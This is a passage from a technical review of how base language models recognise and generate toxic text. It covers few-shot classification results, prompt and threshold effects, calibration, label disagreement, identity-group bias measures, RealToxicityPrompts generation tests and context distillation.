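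A change in the threshold could explain much of Davinci's fall. An F1 of 0.354 is about half the score from always answering "yes" on a balanced test, and a model can score that low by answering "no" too often. The exact prompt probably mattered as well. In the three-example tests by Chiu and colleagues, Davinci had F1 scores of 0.67 for racism and 0.68 for sexism, with "sexist" and "not-sexist" as the answers instead of "yes" and "no". *GLM-130B* repeated the comparison with its own model and rewrote the few-shot yes/no prompt to match the one-example version.

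### Social bias with 32 examples

Prabhumoye, Kocielnik and colleagues (2021) ran more informative tests in *Few-shot Instruction Prompts for Pretrained Language Models to Detect Social Biases*. They compared three pretrained models: two from NVIDIA's Megatron project, with 1.3 billion and 8.3 billion parameters, and MT-NLG, with 530 billion. Their main dataset was SBIC, and they used its whole test set, including the difficult cases.

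The prompt contained 32 labelled posts, 16 from each class, followed by the post to be judged. For the offensiveness test, the question was whether the post could be considered offensive, disrespectful or toxic to anyone. The verdict was whichever answer, "Yes" or "No", the model assigned the higher probability. In the version shown below, the researchers chose the labelled posts that shared the most distinctive words with the post to be judged.

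| Method | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| List of offensive words | 0.583 | 0.709 |
| Similarity to labelled posts, no language model | 0.636 | 0.728 |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 0.621 | 0.735 |
| 8.3 billion parameters | 0.660 | 0.775 |
| 530 billion parameters | 0.786 | 0.822 |
| Earlier fine-tuned model | not reported | 0.788 |

The smallest model did no better than the word-matching baseline in the second row, which checks whether a post shares more words with the offensive or the inoffensive examples. The model's F1 is less impressive than it looks, because 57.8% of the test posts are offensive and always answering "Yes" would score 0.733. The largest model's results can't be explained by word matching or a list of rude words, and it even beat the fine-tuned model on F1.

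The AUC figures probably depend on the classification threshold, although AUC normally doesn't. On a separate question about lewd content, models that flagged almost nothing had AUCs very close to 0.5, as expected if AUC was computed from the final verdicts instead of the underlying probabilities. Each figure would then be the average of the model's accuracy on positive posts and its accuracy on negative posts.

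The lewdness results also show how examples can move the threshold. Only 9.6% of the test posts are lewd, so 32 examples drawn at random would include about three lewd ones if the training posts were similar. The 530-billion-parameter model had an AUC of 0.518 with random examples and 0.733 with 16 lewd and 16 other examples. With random examples, the model had probably been answering "No" to nearly everything because nearly every example was labelled "No".

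The most useful experiment for the elicited and instilled accounts changed the labels. The question was whether a post was intentionally insulting, and the researchers drew a balanced set of examples at random. They then either reversed half of the labels or reversed all of them. The AUCs were:

| Labels in the examples | 1.3 billion | 8.3 billion | 530 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.580 | 0.649 | 0.756 |
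| Half reversed | 0.508 | 0.566 | 0.638 |
| All reversed | 0.445 | 0.485 | 0.447 |

When half the labels are wrong, the examples still show the task and the format but give almost no information about which posts are insulting. With these labels, the largest model still scored about 14 points above chance, down from 26, while the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored about 1 point above chance, down from 8. The 14 points are a rough estimate of how much the largest model could recognise without help from the labels, and may be an underestimate, since wrong labels can also mislead. The scores with uninformative labels rose with model size, unlike the averages in Pan and colleagues. Small base models may already be able to sort film reviews, while recognising an intentional insult takes a larger one.

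When every label was reversed, the largest model scored 0.447. It would have stayed at 0.756 if it had ignored the reversed labels and fallen to 0.244 if it had followed them completely, so the labels had a strong influence but didn't entirely override what it had learned in pretraining. Prabhumoye and colleagues describe the models as robust to wrong labels because they still identified more than a third of cases correctly, but guessing would get half of them right.

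When the researchers tried between 8 and 96 examples on the question of whether a post offends a group, scores levelled off at 32 to 48. The largest model's best AUC, at 48 examples, was only 0.002 above its score at 32. When the researchers cut the pool of labelled posts available as examples from about 35,000 to 100, the model's average AUC over four questions fell only from 0.776 to 0.762. Deleting the question that defined an intentional insult lowered the score by only about 0.02, presumably because the examples made the meaning clear.

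A hundred labelled posts is a very short program by Vergara-Browne and colleagues' measure, and it produced a good score, though well short of perfect. This suggests that the 530-billion-parameter model had learned most of what it needed in pretraining, and that the examples mainly specified which distinction to make and where to draw the line.

### Does recognition grow with size?

The three models in that study may have differed in their training data as well as their size. DeepMind's work on Gopher allows a cleaner comparison because Rae and colleagues trained six models, ranging from 44 million to 280 billion parameters, on the same mixture of text for 300 billion tokens each.

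The researchers tested toxicity detection on CivilComments, using Perspective's definition. They asked whether the text contained "rude, hateful, aggressive, disrespectful or unreasonable language", using a prompt similar to the one Schick and colleagues used for self-diagnosis. The prompt included worked examples, half of them toxic, drawn at random from the training set. The researchers compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 10,000 comments that were not among the examples. They didn't try to optimise the wording or the choice of examples.

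With 20 examples, Gopher reached an AUC of about 0.76, while the smaller models scored at or below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Rae and colleagues note that even Gopher performed well below the best classifiers trained for this task. Its errors also varied by identity group (see the next section).

Because the training data were the same, the difference in scores must come from model size. A larger model might recognise more toxic text, or it might be better at connecting a question with the text above it. AUC removes the effect of the threshold but doesn't separate these explanations, because a model that can't use the question will score 0.5 even if it recognises toxic text.

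The GPT-J results in the previous section suggest that the smaller Gopher models scored at chance partly because of the question format. GPT-J is slightly smaller than the second-largest Gopher model, which has 7.1 billion parameters, but it classified hate speech much better with the generative method than when researchers compared the probabilities of two label descriptions. A model of this size can therefore have some ability that a direct question doesn't reveal. The datasets differ, so this doesn't prove that the smaller Gopher models had the same ability, but their chance scores are only weak evidence that they had none.

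The largest Gopher model has about 39 times as many parameters as the next largest, so the Gopher results can't show whether recognition improves gradually or appears suddenly. The SBIC results favour gradual improvement, since the 8.3-billion-parameter model scored between the other two.

Larger models don't always do better. Prabhumoye and colleagues also used HASOC, a dataset whose basic task is to find posts containing hate, offensive language or profanity. Macro-F1 on this task rose with model size, from 0.530 to 0.585 to 0.658, still well below the 0.788 of a fine-tuned system. But when the models classified insults by whether they had a specific target, the 530-billion-parameter model scored only 0.363, against 0.513 for the 8.3-billion-parameter one. About 85% of those insults were targeted, so labelling every insult "targeted" would have scored about 0.46. The largest model must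 have mislabelled many targeted insults as untargeted, which could be another problem with its threshold.

Training data can also affect few-shot performance when model size stays the same. OPT-175B and Davinci are about equally large, but their few-shot scores on ETHOS were far apart. The possible safety controls make that comparison unreliable, however. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, which follows few-shot performance through pretraining. They tested saved checkpoints of several models with 16 examples per prompt, on 16 datasets covering the same four types of task as Pan and colleagues.

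One of their comparisons was between Pythia-2.8B and MiniCPM-2B, which are similar in size. MiniCPM's developers trained it first on ordinary unlabelled text and later added high-quality labelled data. MiniCPM's few-shot performance had stalled by the second half of the first stage and began to rise again once the labelled data was added, while Pythia's continued to fluctuate. As with Olmo 3, this makes the term "base model" less clear-cut, because a model pretrained on labelled tasks has already had some training in answering questions. The result is an average over all the tasks, so it doesn't show how much the labelled data helped with toxicity in particular.

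Wang and colleagues also found that a model's ability to use what it already knows and its ability to learn new labels often moved in opposite directions between checkpoints. This conflict was generally weaker in the larger Pythia models, which share a training setup with the smaller ones. The researchers suggest that a larger network has room for both abilities. If this also holds for toxicity, part of larger models' advantage in few-shot tests comes from using the examples better, not from recognising toxic text better.

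### Few-shot tests on newer models

Like the zero-shot results, most few-shot results from 2025 and 2026 come from models that are no longer base models, so they can't extend the series of base-model results from GPT-3 to Gopher and MT-NLG. But they show that some of the same problems persist in much more capable models.

*SMARTER* (2025) gave commercial models 16 examples per class and ran each test with three random draws of examples. One task was to sort veiled hate speech into six types, such as irony, threats and white grievance. Even with 96 examples in the prompt, GPT-5-chat's score depended heavily on which ones were drawn, ranging from 0.29 to 0.51. GPT-4.1's scores varied less, from 0.58 to 0.67, on the easier task of separating explicit hate, implicit hate and harmless posts.

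Larger models are not always more accurate. *TOXIFRENCH* (Delaval, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,388 French forum comments, half of them toxic, meaning that they can cause emotional or psychological distress. GPT-4o-mini classified 87% of the comments correctly, and the larger GPT-4o classified 84%.

The comparison may favour the smaller model, because GPT-4o-mini helped to label the dataset. Delaval and colleagues automatically marked a comment as non-toxic if GPT-4o-mini had judged it non-toxic or given it a low toxicity score. They argue that this isn't circular, because people who checked a sample of the automatic labels agreed with all of them. They also estimate that no classifier could score much above 90%, since two human annotators agreed on only about 90% of comments. When models score close to that limit, a difference of a few points may reflect how toxic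 a comment must be before each model flags it, more than how well either recognises toxic text.

The study also tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model that the paper doesn't identify as a base checkpoint. Fine-tuning on labelled French comments raised its balanced accuracy by 10%, enough to overtake GPT-4o. This result doesn't show how much toxic text the model could have recognised after pretraining alone.

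## How prompts, thresholds and labels distort the measurements

The same base model can score higher or lower on a toxicity test depending on how researchers word the prompt, where they set the threshold between toxic and harmless text, and whose labels they treat as correct.

### Changes to the wording

Schick and colleagues reran their self-diagnosis test with altered prompts. The results changed little when they replaced "Yes" and "No" with "yes" and "no" or with "true" and "false", or when they swapped individual words in the question. Accuracy fell slightly when they removed the quotation marks around the text. They suggest that the marks help the model interpret "the above text" as the whole passage.

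Removing the words "Question:" and "Answer:" lowered scores far more, and severely for almost every model, even though the question itself was still there. The two words probably help a base model identify what kind of document it is continuing. A line that begins with "Answer:" nearly always contains an answer, but many things could follow a bare question about an insult. Larger models still did better than smaller ones without these words.

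The researchers also varied the description of toxicity. Smaller models did no better than chance when the question used only the term "toxic language", and Schick and colleagues conclude that these models don't learn enough about toxicity in pretraining. However, smaller models did better with "offensive, abusive or hateful language" than with the standard wording. Some may have learned roughly what abuse is without associating it with the word "toxic", which literally means poisonous.

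Wang and Chang found that wording had a large effect on GPT-2's scores:

| Dataset | Method | Content described in the prompt | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | Generative | Offensive or toxic content | 0.39 |
| HateXplain | Generative | Hate speech | 0.43 |
| HateXplain | Generative | Ethnic slurs or insults to black people | 0.54 |
| Civility | Generative | Offensive or toxic content | 0.42 |
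| Civility | Generative | Ethnic slurs, toxic content or insults to other people | 0.48 |
| SBIC | Yes/no | A list of six adjectives, from "rude" to "disrespectful" | 0.35 |
| SBIC | Yes/no | Very hateful, aggressive, disrespectful language | 0.47 |
| SBIC | Yes/no | Intentional offensiveness or toxicity | 0.55 |

The researchers wrote the best HateXplain prompt after noticing that the dataset's hate speech consisted mainly of ethnic slurs, especially against black people. They thought the other prompts failed because GPT-2 didn't know that hate speech targets a group. But asking for an ethnic slur also makes slurs more probable, so the better prompt may have worked partly by detecting keywords.

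Several of these prompts did worse than guessing, so GPT-2 must have given most posts the same label or tended to choose the wrong one. Wang and Chang observe that long lists of adjectives often made GPT-2 give the opposite label. A model that couldn't recognise offensive posts would be unlikely to be wrong so consistently, so the score of 0.35 probably reflects the prompt more than GPT-2's ability to recognise them.

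The study's results on model size also depended on the method. Scores rose as GPT-2 got larger when the study used the generative method, but showed no clear trend when it used the yes/no question. A researcher who used only the yes/no question might have concluded that size doesn't matter.

### Why models favour one answer

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) investigated why small changes to a prompt affect results so much. They tested GPT-2 and three sizes of GPT-3 on tasks including film reviews, news topics and factual questions. None involved toxicity, but the causes the team found apply to any test that compares the probabilities of fixed answers.

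In one experiment, the prompt contained four labelled sentences from film reviews, and reordering them could move the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 54.3% to 93.4%. The researchers also tried 15 formats, including questions and answers, conversations and imitation web pages. Some formats gave higher average accuracy, but in all of them accuracy varied widely with the choice of examples. The variation remained high with 16 examples and sometimes with larger models.

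Zhao and colleagues trace the variation to three biases. Models tend to give the answer that appears most often in the examples, the answer nearest the end of the prompt, and words that are common in pretraining text. When three positive reviews came before one negative review in the prompt, GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of the test sentences negative. In a test with 14 equally common topics, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

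The first habit may explain why GPT-3 gained nothing from a single example of hate speech. A zero-shot test has no example labels to copy, but the model can still favour "No" because it is the more common continuation.

These biases usually shift all the scores in the same direction. With one film-review prompt, GPT-3 scored many negative sentences above the usual threshold of 0.5 for "Positive", so they were misclassified. With a threshold of 0.68, it would have been right 94% of the time. Most of the errors came from the threshold, since GPT-3 had put the sentences in nearly the right order.

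### Correcting the bias with an empty text

Researchers normally need labelled examples to find a better threshold. Zhao and colleagues instead estimate the bias by giving the model an input with no content, such as "N/A" or an empty string. A sentiment classifier should score such an input as 50% positive, but GPT-3 scored "N/A" as 61.8% positive with one two-example prompt. Like the calibrated baseline in *Gen-Z*, their correction divides each answer's probability by the probability the model gives that answer for the input with no content, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

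For a yes/no test, let p be the score of a text and c the score of the empty input. The corrected score is

p′ = (p / c) / (p / c + (1 − p) / (1 − c))

Suppose a model gives a toxic text 0.375, a harmless text 0.167 (one sixth) and the empty input 0.20:

| Text | Raw score | "Yes" divided by 0.20 | "No" divided by 0.80 | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.375 | 1.875 | 0.781 | 0.706 |
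| Harmless | 0.167 | 0.833 | 1.042 | 0.444 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the raw scores label both texts harmless, while the corrected scores label both correctly. But the toxic text scored higher even before the correction, so the model had already ranked the two texts correctly.

With only two possible answers, the corrected score is above 0.5 exactly when p is greater than c, so the correction is the same as lowering the threshold on the raw scores from 0.5 to c, which is 0.20 here. This can greatly improve accuracy, but it can't change the AUC of a given prompt, because the texts stay in the same order.

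The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points on the tasks that Zhao and colleagues tested.

In toxicity tests, the correction also treats a right answer as bias. "N/A" is a harmless comment, so a model that recognises toxic text should answer "No" when asked whether it is rude. The 50% target makes sense for sentiment, because "N/A" is neither a good nor a bad film review, but it doesn't suit toxicity. If the model above gave the empty input 0.05, the corrected test would flag every text that scored higher than 0.05, including the harmless one at 0.167. An empty input can't show how much of a low score comes from a general preference for "No" and how much from a correct judgement.

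*Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a similar failure on another task, deciding whether a sentence answers a question. When both the question and the sentence are "N/A", the model tends to predict a match because the two strings are identical. *Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models* (2024) generates many meaningless texts to use as empty inputs and prioritises those that the answer phrase follows most naturally. This improved results on its classification tasks, but meaningless texts are still harmless, so for toxicity it is probably safer to set the threshold on separate labelled examples, as Schick and colleagues did.

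### Competition between answers that mean the same thing

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes another way comparing probabilities can mislead. A language model divides its probability among all possible continuations, including different wordings of the same answer. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". But it gives "U.S. of A." a lower probability than "Canada", because "U.S. of A." is a rare way to write the name.

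Their remedy is to measure how much the question raises the probability of each answer. For an answer y and a question x, the score is

P(y | x) / P(y | domain)

The "domain" is a short, general lead-in without the question, such as "the answer is:". A rare phrase can then score highest if the question makes it much more likely than it is after the lead-in alone.

Holtzman and colleagues tested the method on four sizes of GPT-3. The table shows how accurate ordinary probabilities and the adjusted scores were on film reviews and on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages.

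| GPT-3 parameters | Film reviews, ordinary | Film reviews, adjusted | Yes/no questions, ordinary | Yes/no questions, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 53.7% | 72.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% |
| 6.7 billion | 54.5% | 80.0% | 61.0% | 61.0% |
| 13 billion | 69.0% | 81.0% | 61.1% | 60.3% |
| 175 billion | 63.6% | 71.4% | 62.5% | 64.0% |

The adjustment helped a great deal with film reviews but not consistently with the yes/no questions in BoolQ. There, a baseline that ignored both the passage and the question scored 62.2% for two of the model sizes, and only the largest model beat it. This doesn't prove that the yes/no format was to blame, because BoolQ also requires careful reading. But since these models had trouble with yes/no questions about passages unrelated to abuse, a poor result on a yes/no toxicity test needn't mean that a model can't recognise abuse.

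In the zero-shot section's self-diagnosis example, the model gave "Yes" a probability of 0.012 and "No" a probability of 0.020, for a score of 0.375. Suppose "yeah", "it does" and similar answers had a combined probability of 0.015, and other ways of saying no had 0.003. The totals would then be 0.027 for yes and 0.023 for no, and the score would be 0.54.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competition can't change the verdict if the total probability of all unlisted answers is smaller than the gap between the two most likely listed ones. In the example, the unlisted answers have a total probability of 0.968 and the gap is 0.008, so competition could have changed the verdict, though it may not have. Competition probably had little effect on Schick and colleagues' averages, because they got similar results with "Yes" and "No"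 as with "true" and "false", and the two pairs have different synonyms.

### Ranking, threshold and calibration

The film-review experiment showed that a model can rank texts well and still label many of them wrongly.

Calibration is separate from both ranking and the choice of threshold, despite the title *Calibrate Before Use*. Zhao and colleagues note that they use the word as an engineer would when zeroing a voltmeter. In the statistical sense, a model is well calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the texts that score around 0.7 are toxic. One way to measure calibration is to sort the N texts into groups with similar scores and compute

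calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |s_b − t_b|

Here n_b is the number of texts in group b, s_b is their average score and t_b is the share of them that are toxic.

A model can rank comments well but be badly calibrated, or the reverse. Halving every score leaves the AUC unchanged but makes a well-calibrated model underestimate toxicity. On CivilComments, where 8% of comments are toxic, a model that gave every comment a score of 0.08 would be perfectly calibrated overall, but its AUC would be 0.5 because it would rank no comment above another.

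Calibration also depends on how common toxic text is. Suppose the corrected score of 0.706 is well calibrated on a test where half the texts are toxic. A text with that score then has odds of 2.4 to 1 of being toxic. If only 8% of texts are toxic, the starting odds are 8 to 92 instead of 1 to 1. Multiplying 2.4 by 8/92 gives odds of about 0.21, or a probability of 17%, so a moderator who read 0.706 as the probability would greatly overestimate the risk.

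A prompt can shift the threshold in newer models too, without changing accuracy much. Delaval and colleagues tested several prompts with an instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B on their French benchmark.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Toxic comments caught | Harmless comments passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 76.5% | 62.8% | 90.2% |
| Detailed definition | 77.2% | 65.6% | 88.9% |
| One toxic example | 80.8% | 81.8% | 79.8% |
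| Four examples, two of each kind | 79.1% | 89.8% | 68.4% |
| Ten examples, five of each kind | 80.6% | 85.6% | 75.6% |

Accuracy varied by less than 5 percentage points, but the share of toxic comments the model caught rose from 63% with the simple question to 90% with four examples. The examples mainly made the model more likely to flag comments. Reporting only the share of toxic comments caught would have made the model seem much better at recognising toxicity.

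DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, was more stable. It correctly classified 97% to 99% of the toxic comments with every prompt, but only 68% to 74% of the harmless ones. Delaval and colleagues found that most models they tested overestimated toxicity, and suggest poor calibration may be partly why.

### Errors and disagreements in the labels

A ranking that is perfect by one set of labels may be wrong by another. We can infer very little about how well GPT2-XL agrees with people from its correlation of 0.64 with Perspective and Perspective's correlation of 0.65 with human annotators.

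If a model's correlation with Perspective is a, and Perspective's correlation with people is b, the model's correlation with people must lie between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With a = 0.64 and b = 0.65, the model's correlation with human judgements could be anywhere from about −0.17 to almost 1. This range assumes that both correlations come from the same set of texts, which they don't. A negative correlation is unlikely, because people and Perspective both react to obvious insults, but finding where the model falls in the range requires human labels.

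Human labels can also distort the measurements. In the French study, a second annotator checked 500 comments, half of which the first had labelled toxic and half harmless. The second annotator agreed on 97% of the toxic comments but only 84% of the harmless ones. Most of the disagreements were therefore over comments that only the second annotator called toxic, and most of those comments got a "maybe yes" rather than a firm "yes". The two annotators may have ranked the comments similarly but set different thresholds. A model that used the second annotator's threshold would lose about 10 points of accuracy on the first annotator's labels, even if it recognised toxicity equally well.

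One annotator reported finding a comment's political view on immigration offensive but not being sure whether the comment was toxic or they just disagreed with it. Another difficult comment insulted someone who seemed to have harassed the user first. The dataset leaves out the rest of each conversation, so neither a person nor a model could always tell whether such comments were toxic. When the first annotator relabelled the 500 comments, 97% to 98% of the labels stayed the same, but the annotator was unsure about nearly 10% of the comments.

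Tests that require a model to name the type of harm add another source of error. Kou and colleagues discuss a message in which someone hates a neighbour and wants to harm him without getting caught. They count it as violent content, a risk of physical harm and deceptive activity. If a dataset gives the message only one of these labels, a model that names another gets no credit for a valid answer. This matters less for tests that only require a model to judge whether a text is toxic.

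### Harmless comments about identity groups

Some errors mainly affect texts about particular groups of people. In the CivilComments data that Borkan and colleagues released, 8% of all comments are toxic, compared with 28% of those that mention homosexual people and 21% of those that mention transgender people. A model that treats any mention of these groups as a sign of toxicity will do better than chance on such data, but it will also flag many harmless comments.

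Borkan and colleagues introduced three versions of AUC to detect this. All three compare harmless comments with toxic ones, but each uses different subsets of the comments. The "background" is every comment that isn't about the group, and "positive" means toxic.

| Measure | Harmless texts | Toxic texts | Meaning of a low value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | About the group | About the group | The model confuses toxic and harmless comments about the group |
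| Background positive, subgroup negative (BPSN) AUC | About the group | Background | Harmless comments about the group score too high |
| Background negative, subgroup positive (BNSP) AUC | Background | About the group | Toxic comments about the group score too low |

Suppose a model scores ordinary harmless comments 0.2 and ordinary toxic comments 0.6, but harmless comments about one religion 0.7 and toxic ones 0.9. The ranking within each set is perfect, so the subgroup AUC is 1. The BPSN AUC is 0 because every harmless comment about the religion scores higher than every ordinary toxic comment, so no single threshold can work for both sets.

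DeepMind applied these measures to Gopher with 20 examples in the prompt. The BPSN AUC was low for Muslims, so Gopher tended to score harmless comments about Muslims as toxic. The BNSP AUC was low for atheists, which means Gopher tended to miss toxic comments about them.

Gopher probably learned its false associations in pretraining, since twenty randomly chosen examples could hardly have taught it opposite errors about Muslims and atheists. If so, what pretraining teaches about toxicity includes some prejudice from web text, and a high overall AUC doesn't rule this out. Wang and Chang argue that zero-shot tests are less likely to introduce false associations, because the model has no labels to learn them from, but such tests wouldn't remove associations the model already had.

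Perspective has shown the same flaw. Borkan and colleagues tested two versions of it on 77,000 simple sentences built from templates with 50 identity terms. For the word "homosexual", the first version had a subgroup AUC of 0.98, which means it could separate toxic from harmless sentences containing the word. But its BPSN AUC was only 0.43, which means a harmless sentence containing the word scored higher than a toxic sentence about another group more often than not. After Jigsaw added more harmless training examples with such words, the BPSN AUC rose to 0.91. A base model that matched the first version's scores would have looked accurate partly because it made the same mistakes.

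Smaller biases don't always show up in AUC. Borkan and colleagues therefore also measure how often a text about a group scores higher than a background text with the same label. In the newer version of Perspective, harmless sentences containing "black" scored higher than other harmless sentences about 82% of the time, although their BPSN AUC rounded to 1.0. This difference does no harm at a well-chosen threshold, but a lower threshold would wrongly flag sentences containing "black" before other harmless sentences.

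### What a fair test reports

A base model can fail with one prompt because it didn't treat the text as a question, was biased towards "No" over "Yes", or didn't connect the description in the prompt with what it had learned in training. None of these failures shows that the model can't recognise toxic text. Strong evidence that it can't would need an AUC near 0.5 with many prompts and with both the yes/no and generative methods.

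Reporting only the best of many prompts has the opposite effect. Suppose a researcher tries 20 prompts on a balanced set of 200 texts, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 50%. Chance typically moves each measured accuracy by about 3.5 points, and the best of 20 independent results will average about 57%. With 10,000 texts, the best result would average only about 51%, so a larger test set removes most of this luck. But it doesn't remove the advantage of fitting a prompt to a particular dataset. Wang and Chang's HateXplain prompt scored well partly because they already knew what the dataset's hate speech looked like.

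A fair test would therefore use several prompts and report the typical score and the range as well as the best score. If it selects a preferred prompt, it should do so using separate texts. For each prompt, it would report the AUC and the accuracy at a threshold also set on separate texts. The test texts should include borderline cases and have labels from several people, with a measure of how often those people agreed. The test should also include a word list scored on the same texts, since on Civility a list beat every method that Wang and Chang tried with GPT-2.

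The test should also include pairs of sentences that are identical except for the group they mention, such as "My new neighbours are Muslim" and "My new neighbours are Christian". If the first scores much higher for toxicity, the model is reacting to the group, since neither sentence is abusive. The test also needs real comments, because Borkan and colleagues found more bias when testing on real comments than on their template sentences.

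## Generation tests: why a model that recognises toxic text still writes it

In the tests so far, a model judges a finished text, whereas a generation test gives it the start of a text and scores what it writes next. Base models often write abuse in generation tests, but this doesn't show that they can't recognise it, because training a model only to predict text doesn't teach it to avoid words that it could identify as abusive.

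### How RealToxicityPrompts works

The most widely used generation test is *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). The researchers took sentences from a large collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and scored each sentence for toxicity with Perspective API. Toxic sentences are rare on the web, so they drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the score range. They then cut each sentence in half and used the first half, about 12 tokens on average, as the prompt. About 22,000 of the 100,000 prompts count as toxic, meaning they score at least 0.5 on their own.

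The model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective scores them all. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over the prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

| Model | Maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Maximum toxicity, other prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, other prompts |
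|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2 (smallest) | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.50 |

Both measures describe a model's worst attempt out of 25, so they are higher than they would be for a single continuation. If all the non-toxic prompts carried the same risk, GPT-2 would reach a toxicity probability of 0.48 by writing something toxic 2.6% of the time, since 1 − 0.974²⁵ is about 0.48. The true average must be somewhat higher, because some prompts are much riskier than others. Many of the non-toxic prompts that led every model to write something toxic ended with an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of".

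Perspective is also less reliable on machine-written text. The researchers' own judgments agreed with Perspective on 88% of 100 web documents, but on only 80% of 100 texts by GPT-2. Perspective was reacting to more than swear words, since blocking every word on a list of profanity and slurs only lowered GPT-2's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.48 to 0.43.

### Toxic output and model size

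In the few-shot tests, the largest Gopher model recognised toxic comments much better than the smaller ones. Rae and colleagues also had all six models continue a tenth of the RealToxicityPrompts prompts. After toxic prompts, the larger models' continuations were more toxic, although the increase levelled off at around 7 billion parameters.

When the models wrote with no prompt at all, their output was slightly less toxic than their training data, and it did not become more toxic with size. Larger models followed the tone of the prompt more closely, but they were not more abusive in general. This is easy to misread in the paper because a later passage uses "unprompted" for models that were continuing toxic openings without instructions on how to behave.

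Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, reported a similar trend for Anthropic's models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They used 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic prompts from the same dataset, and an open-source toxicity detector instead of Perspective. Toxicity rose steadily with model size after both kinds of prompt. The rise after non-toxic prompts is harder to explain as the model matching the prompt's tone, though some of these prompts may lead naturally to an insult without containing one.

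GPT-2 and GPT-3 have nearly identical scores in the table above, although GPT-3 is far larger. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) offers a likely explanation. It tested 62 models in up to 17 languages, using much longer prompts of about 400 tokens. Across base models from different developers, the correlation between size and toxicity was only 0.015. Within the Pythia family, whose models share the same training data, toxicity rose with size until about 2.8 billion parameters and then levelled off. Size seems to matter when everything else is equal, but differences between developers can hide its effect. Scoring each model on the worst of its 25 attempts may also hide differences between models that nearly always produce at least one toxic continuation.

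Recognition and toxic writing both increased with size in the Gopher models, but at different sizes. Toxic writing had stopped increasing by about 7 billion parameters, where the model still did no better than guessing when asked whether a text was toxic. Models of this size evidently continued toxic and harmless openings differently before they could answer a question about the difference. This may have been quite shallow, such as following one swear word with another, but it's another reason to doubt that the smaller models' chance scores meant they had learned nothing about toxicity.

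### Why predicting text rewards matching the context

During pretraining, the model pays a penalty of −log q for each token, where q is the probability it had given to the token that actually came next. Suppose that, after a certain kind of angry opening, 30% of web texts continue with an insult. A model that gives the insult a probability of q has an average penalty of

L(q) = −0.3 log q − 0.7 log(1 − q)

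The penalty is lowest when q is 0.3, where it is about 0.61. If the model gave an insult a probability of only 0.01, the penalty would be 1.39, more than twice as high, and training would push q back towards 0.3. When the trained model writes by picking words at random according to their probabilities, it will produce an insult in about 30% of such cases.

The formula has no term for harm, but a model gets a lower penalty on both angry and friendly exchanges if it can tell them apart, because it can then predict insults in the angry ones and thanks in the friendly ones. Training therefore rewards the model both for distinguishing toxic contexts from harmless ones and for writing toxic text in the toxic ones. This would explain why the two abilities grow together.

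Generation tests fit this account. Jain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 between the toxicity of a prompt and that of a base model's continuation. *GLaM* (2021), which describes a large Google language model, also reports that the toxicity of the model's continuations closely followed that of the prompt.

Gehman and colleagues provide another example with CTRL, a model that takes a marker for the type of text it should write. With only the Wikipedia marker as a prompt, its output was much less toxic than that of the other models. When it also had to continue the sentence openings, its output was nearly as toxic as theirs, so a dozen tokens of existing text largely outweighed the marker.

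Models seem to follow the prompt far more than human writers do, but this difference is partly a result of how the researchers chose the human sentences. In those sentences, the toxicity of the first half has a slight negative correlation (−0.08) with that of the second. A sentence with a high overall toxicity score and a mild first half must have the abuse in its second half. *GLaM* makes the same point about the surprisingly toxic human continuations of mild prompts. The correlation is therefore weak evidence of how people usually continue an angry sentence.

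### What a respectful prompt changes

If base models write abuse because it fits the context, a different context should reduce it without further training. Rae and colleagues tested this by putting a description of a conversation before the user's message. The description included an instruction for Gopher to be "respectful, polite, and inclusive" and the start of a conversation in which Gopher behaved that way. They also turned the RealToxicityPrompts material into user questions.

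With this prompt, Gopher's replies no longer became more toxic as the model got larger. From 117 million parameters upwards, they tended to become slightly less toxic, except after the most toxic questions. Rae and colleagues suggest that larger models can take better account of the instructions. Because the questions differed from the original sentence openings, the prompt may not explain the whole change.

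Askell and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the same 1,000 openings with and without a prompt. The prompt consisted of 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. None showed the assistant resisting a harmful request. The prompt reduced toxicity, and after toxic openings the reduction grew with model size. With the prompt, larger models appeared to write less toxic text than smaller ones, the reverse of the original trend.

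They then trained the models to do without the prompt, using a method called context distillation. The original model reads a text with the 14 conversations in front of it, and a copy that sees only the text learns to give the same next-token probabilities. If C is the prompt, X the text, p₀ the original model and p_θ the copy, training minimises

L(θ) = D_KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X))

where D_KL measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The copy turned out about as non-toxic as the model with the prompt. This is a change to the weights that makes a model less toxic, yet nobody labelled a text as toxic or compared two answers. The information came from the original model's own predictions and a few thousand words of good manners.

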